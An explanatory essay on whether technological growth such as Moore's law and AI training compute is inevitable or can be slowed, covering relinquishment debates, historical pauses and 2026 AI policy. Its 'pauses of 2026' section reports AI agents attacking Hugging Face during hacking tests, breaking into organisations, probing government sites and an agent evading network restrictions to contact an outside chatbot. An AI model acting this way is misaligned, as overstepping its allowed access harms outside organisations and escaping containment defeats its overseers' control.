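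By the 1990s the chip industry was planning around Moore's law. A chip maker can't shrink its circuits alone, because it needs finer lenses, purer chemicals and new machines from many other firms, all at about the same time. A supplier that finishes two years early or two years late may have no customers. American chip makers therefore began to publish a shared roadmap, which set out the dimensions chips should reach in future years and the problems engineers had to solve first. The roadmap became international in 1998, and its final edition appeared in 2016.

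*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) traces the roadmaps to Moore and his closest associates. Intel could keep to Moore's law only if other companies developed the right materials and equipment, so Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry. The shared schedule helped Intel dominate the business until the mid-2010s. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore as saying that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

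The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), describes such trends as self-fulfilling prophecies, which continue partly because people expect them to. His best example is the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers broadly agreed on how quickly speeds would rise, for instance tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 therefore decided it had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told him the chips would be about four times as fast, so he used several processors at once to get the remaining factor of 2.5.

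The expected rate of growth also held designers back, because managers used it to judge how ambitious a machine could realistically be. A more ambitious machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail, and few customers would pay over $20 million.

Mollick thinks competition also kept chipmakers to the schedule. In the late 1970s the Japanese government spent $250 million helping five companies catch up in chip manufacturing. American firms were then preparing the next memory chip, which would store 64 kilobits, and were late because they tried to include innovations they would need for the one after it. The Japanese firms improved their existing designs, reached the market almost two years earlier, and held three-quarters of the world market for these chips by 1983. Before foreign competition, the American delay would have postponed the whole generation of chips. Now a company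 could lose its market by trying to move faster than the schedule as well as by falling behind it.

### The case for a deeper cause

Kurzweil knew of this explanation in 2001. In an essay that year, he quoted Randy Isaac of IBM, who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil thinks Moore's law is only one sign of the exponential growth that any evolutionary process produces.

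The timing partly supports him. In Nordhaus's data, price-performance doubled every 18 to 20 months between 1945 and 1965, before Moore made his prediction, faster than in the two decades that followed. The prediction therefore can't have started the growth, and at most it helped to sustain it.

The historian Paul Ceruzzi defends a limited form of determinism on similar grounds in *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism* (2005). He argues that the number of components on a chip rose at nearly the same rate through wars, recessions and changes of government, and that society had to adapt to the results. He limits this claim to chips and offers it as a reply to historians of technology, who usually stress how society shapes machines.

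But steady growth can be the result of deliberate control. A thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature by turning up the heating when the room gets cold. Similarly, Bloom and colleagues found that the chip industry used 18 times as many researchers to maintain the same doubling time. This is what one would expect of companies trying to meet a target.

Public decisions also shaped the industry before Moore's article. In 1956 AT&T, whose laboratory had invented the transistor, settled an antitrust case with the American government. As *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* explains, the settlement barred the company from selling such devices commercially and made it share its patents with the rest of the industry. The government also bought nearly all the first integrated circuits, for missiles and spacecraft.

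Physics still limits what expectations can achieve, though. Intel expected the design behind its Pentium 4 to reach about 10 gigahertz, but heat limited it to 3.8. MacKenzie accepts that many predictions fail and that the material world limits which trends people can sustain. Misa (2019) also looks for a middle way, in which each era's economic and political structures favour some technologies over others. A middle way seems the best reading of Moore's law, since the properties of silicon made it possible to shrink transistors for decades, while companies and governments decided how hard to pursue it.

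Training compute depends even more on decisions, since most of its growth comes from spending rather than cheaper chips. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take if budgets kept growing and if they stayed flat. It assumes that each year training compute now grows by a factor of 4.5, price-performance improves by 30 percent, and algorithmic efficiency triples.

| Measure | Budgets keep growing | Budgets stop growing |
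|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.6 years | 26 years |
| Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency | 2.7 years | 5.1 years |

Freezing budgets would greatly slow the growth of computing power, but better algorithms would make up for much of the loss. This probably understates the freeze's effect, because researchers also need computing power to find those algorithms.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

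Bill Joy wanted people to stop some research altogether. In his Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy (2000) compares the weapons of the twentieth century with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Governments developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, using materials that are hard to obtain. Companies are developing the newer technologies for profit, and misusing them might require little more than knowledge.

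Their products might also copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a microbe that doubled every hour would become nearly 17 million microbes in a day. Joy feared that one accident or one malicious person could do irreversible harm.

Joy rejects the defences he considers. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system of tiny machines to destroy dangerous ones. Joy replies that it might attack the living world it was meant to protect. He also doubts that people could escape their problems by moving into space. He therefore favours relinquishment, which he describes as limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

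Joy concludes from the history of the atomic bomb that people have to decide early whether to pursue a technology. American physicists began the project because they feared that Hitler would build a bomb first. The work continued after Germany surrendered, before the first test, and Joy thinks the most likely reason is the project's momentum.

To enforce relinquishment, he proposes inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Scientists would also take an ethical oath and report violations. He admits that companies would lose some secrecy and individuals some privacy, and that inspections are hardest when forbidden work looks like legitimate work, as it often does in biology.

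### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepts that the dangers are real and says that he and Joy disagree about how much to give up. People could give up all technology, a whole field such as nanotechnology, or only particular dangerous practices, and Kurzweil supports the last option. He backs a Foresight Institute guideline against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment. He also likes a design in which a machine must fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, so its owners can stop it from multiplying.

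He rejects a ban on a whole field because it would deny treatments to people with cancer and other diseases and harm the economy of any country that accepted it. It would also drive the research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise to themselves. The Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* adds that a ban would block the research needed for defence.

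His best-known objection is political. In his 2003 testimony to Congress, *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, he said that nanotechnology was advancing on hundreds of fronts, so giving it up would mean giving up essentially all technology. He said this would require a "Brave New World totalitarian scenario".

This argument is convincing for nanotechnology, which overlaps with ordinary chemistry, medicine and chip making, but less so for work that needs rare and expensive equipment. A small group might hide a biology laboratory, but it couldn't secretly build an advanced chip factory, which costs more than 20 billion dollars, or the data centres that train the largest AI models. A government could limit the training of these models by inspecting a few companies, without watching everyone.

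Kurzweil also argues from the example of computer viruses, whose harm he estimated at less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks. He concedes that viruses rarely kill anyone, but expects people to respond much more strongly to a deadlier threat. They probably would, but their response could come too late if the first outbreak were the disaster. His own proposals include regulation and computer-assisted police surveillance, so he too would give up some privacy for safety.

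### Three technologies that people held back

Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment is biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and most countries later joined a treaty banning them. Moral revulsion played a part, but there were also military reasons, since the weapons were slow and unpredictable and the United States already had nuclear ones. Joy adds that poorer countries and terrorists could easily have copied biological weapons once they were invented.

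Joy's example is seriously flawed because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The treaty had no inspectors, so this case supports Joy's demand for verification more than his hope that countries will keep their promises.

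Genetic engineering is a better example of restraint for reasons of safety. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, who had no economic reason to stop, asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers observed the pause until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions under which most of the work could resume. Human insulin made by modified bacteria reached patients in 1982. The pause was short and narrow, and a small profession was asked only to delay its experiments.

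Economic causes mattered more for supersonic airliners. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* describes how the US Air Force began extending curves of past progress in the early 1950s to help decide which aircraft to fund. The cruising speed of airliners had also been rising, from about 200 miles an hour in the mid-1930s to nearly 600 in the late 1950s, but then it stopped. Congress ended funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, partly because of cost and partly because of worries about noise and the atmosphere. Britain and France built Concorde, but it used so much fuel that only their own national airlines flew it regularly, and they retired it in 2003.

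An established trend can therefore stop because customers won't pay enough for the next step. AI differs from all three cases because companies and governments expect enormous gains from it. Those expectations make a long pause much harder to sustain than the one in genetics, even if a large data centre is easier to inspect than a laboratory.

### Changing direction instead of speed

Some people would rather influence which technologies advance than slow all of them down. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and fellow MIT economist Simon Johnson argue that new machines raise most people's wages only when they make workers more useful and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. They want companies to build AI that helps nurses, teachers and electricians do more, instead of AI that replaces them.

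One of their proposals concerns taxes, which in the United States are much higher on labour than on equipment and software. Suppose the rates are 25 percent and 5 percent, and a job costs a company $100 before tax if a worker does it and $115 if a machine does. With tax, the worker costs $125 and the machine about $121, so the company will choose the machine even though it costs more before tax. Equal tax rates would remove this incentive.

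Engineers' habits, like taxes, can influence the direction of technology. MacKenzie discusses David Noble's study of American factories, which quotes an engineer who said that "if the cost comparison favored labor but we were close, I would mechanize anyway". Noble concluded that managers cared more about controlling workers than about profit. MacKenzie disagrees, because a company that sacrificed profit for control would shrink unless something protected it. Military funding protected companies in the industry Noble studied, and Japanese companies that cared less about control later took much of the market. Competition therefore limits how long a costly habit will last.

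It is hard to predict whether an AI tool will help workers or replace them. A program that writes code makes a programmer more productive, but it may also let her employer hire fewer programmers. A subsidy for AI that helps workers could easily end up paying for tools that also replace them.

Differential technology development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, aims to make defences arrive before the dangers they protect against. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives five years before its defence and brings a 5 percent risk of disaster in each of those years. The chance of avoiding disaster throughout is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 percent. Bringing the defence forward by three years raises that chance to 90 percent. Delaying the dangerous technology by three years has the same effect, so it does not have to be stopped permanently.

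Vitalik Buterin turned this idea into a programme he calls "d/acc", where the "d" stands mainly for defensive and decentralised. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he agrees with Andreessen that technology has done great good but thinks its direction matters. He wants faster progress on vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking information. He prefers these to a powerful world government, which could protect people from dangerous technology but might become dangerous itself.

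In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin also considered requiring large AI chips to get weekly permission from several international bodies to keep running. Withholding permission would let the world cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year, a 90 percent cut returns it to its level about a year and a half earlier, and a 99 percent cut to its level about three years earlier. The plan resembles the central server that Kurzweil favoured for nanotechnology, and it fits poorly with Buterin's wish to decentralise power.

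Defence and attack are also hard to separate in software, because the same skill can find a weakness to repair or to exploit. A policy that favours defence may have to control who uses a tool first, because it can't make the tool purely defensive.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that drastic measures are necessary. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because companies had to reorganise their buildings and work. They expect a similar delay with AI, which would give people time to decide how to use it. They favour strengthening society's resilience over keeping AI in a few hands, because restrictions concentrate power and can fail all at once.

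Business surveys partly support them. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 percent. Slow adoption also doesn't protect people from a system that causes harm before its release, as one did in 2026.

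### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

Both companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. These delays were short relative to the industry's pace of growth. At 4.5-fold growth a year, training compute rises by about 6 percent in two weeks.

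OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had evaded network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

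These decisions count against the idea that nobody can stop, but competition still limits how long one company will stop alone. In February, before the incidents, Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause when safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company with a six-month lead can pause for three months and stay ahead.

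Amodei addressed this problem on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This was the only one of the three steps a company could take alone. Coordination requires rivals to agree, and an agreement to slow down could break competition law.

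Others opposed a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry didn't need one, and pointed out that his company had voluntarily delayed a model over safety and security concerns. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

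The next table shows who made these decisions and what obliges them to follow through. It includes New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

| Decision | Who made it | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Nothing except each company's own policy |
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic, then OpenAI | A public promise |
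| White House accord | Trump and six companies | A public promise |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's legislature and governor | State law |

People outside the companies can enforce a decision only through the law, which doesn't limit how fast AI advances. Hugging Face had no say in the test that led to the attack on it, and neither did people in other countries, whose governments didn't sign the accord. The European Union has tougher rules than the United States, but in July it postponed its requirements for high-risk AI until December 2027 and August 2028.

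### Electricity, chips and planning permission

Growth may slow even if nobody decides to slow it. In September 2026 Epoch ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. Running continuously at full capacity, it would use as much electricity as roughly 800,000 American homes. If the largest data centre doubled its power every year, it would need about 30 gigawatts after five years, or 6 percent of average American electricity use. After nine years it would need as much as the whole country uses now.

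Companies can build their own power stations, but they have to wait for turbines, transformers and connections to the grid. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that these waits could delay about a fifth of planned data-centre projects.

The supply of chips depends on very few companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the leading AI chips. This gives governments some control. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have still built strong models, though in September 2026 their best open models scored about 46 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with about 58 for the leading American model. The restrictions may have slowed China, but they also gave Chinese companies a reason to develop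 their own chips.

Local governments can also refuse permission to build. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows local opposition, counted $64 billion worth of American data center projects that residents and officials blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Most opponents objected to noise, water use or higher electricity bills rather than to the prospect of superintelligence. A company can often build somewhere else, so a refusal protects one town but doesn't necessarily slow the industry.

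### What the public wants

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development in return for safety. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults that year. It found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it is proven safe, and 5 percent supported fast development without regulation.

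Opinion is less one-sided elsewhere. In the 25 countries the Pew Research Center surveyed in 2025, a median of 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, while 16 percent were more excited than concerned. Many of the others were equally concerned and excited.

All these surveys predate the incidents of 2026, and support for slower progress might fall if the questions mentioned drawbacks such as delayed medical treatments. People also use AI products while telling pollsters they are worried about them, but their use doesn't show that they want the next versions built as fast as possible.

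People who want slower progress may not demand it if they think it is impossible. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* warned that citizens who ought to decide how schools, clinics and workplaces use technology will give up if they believe its course is fixed. *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (Dotson, 2015) also treats such beliefs as an obstacle to democratic control.

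Critics of AI can encourage the same belief. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* gives the example of a lecture that the American senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025. The lecture warned that AI could wipe out the working class but presented AI as a force with nobody in charge.

MacKenzie found that this belief affected the development of nuclear missiles. Some people thought more accurate missiles were dangerous because they made a surprise attack more tempting. Yet these people often didn't oppose the missiles, because they assumed no arms treaty could stop accuracy from improving. Their failure to object helped make the improvement possible.
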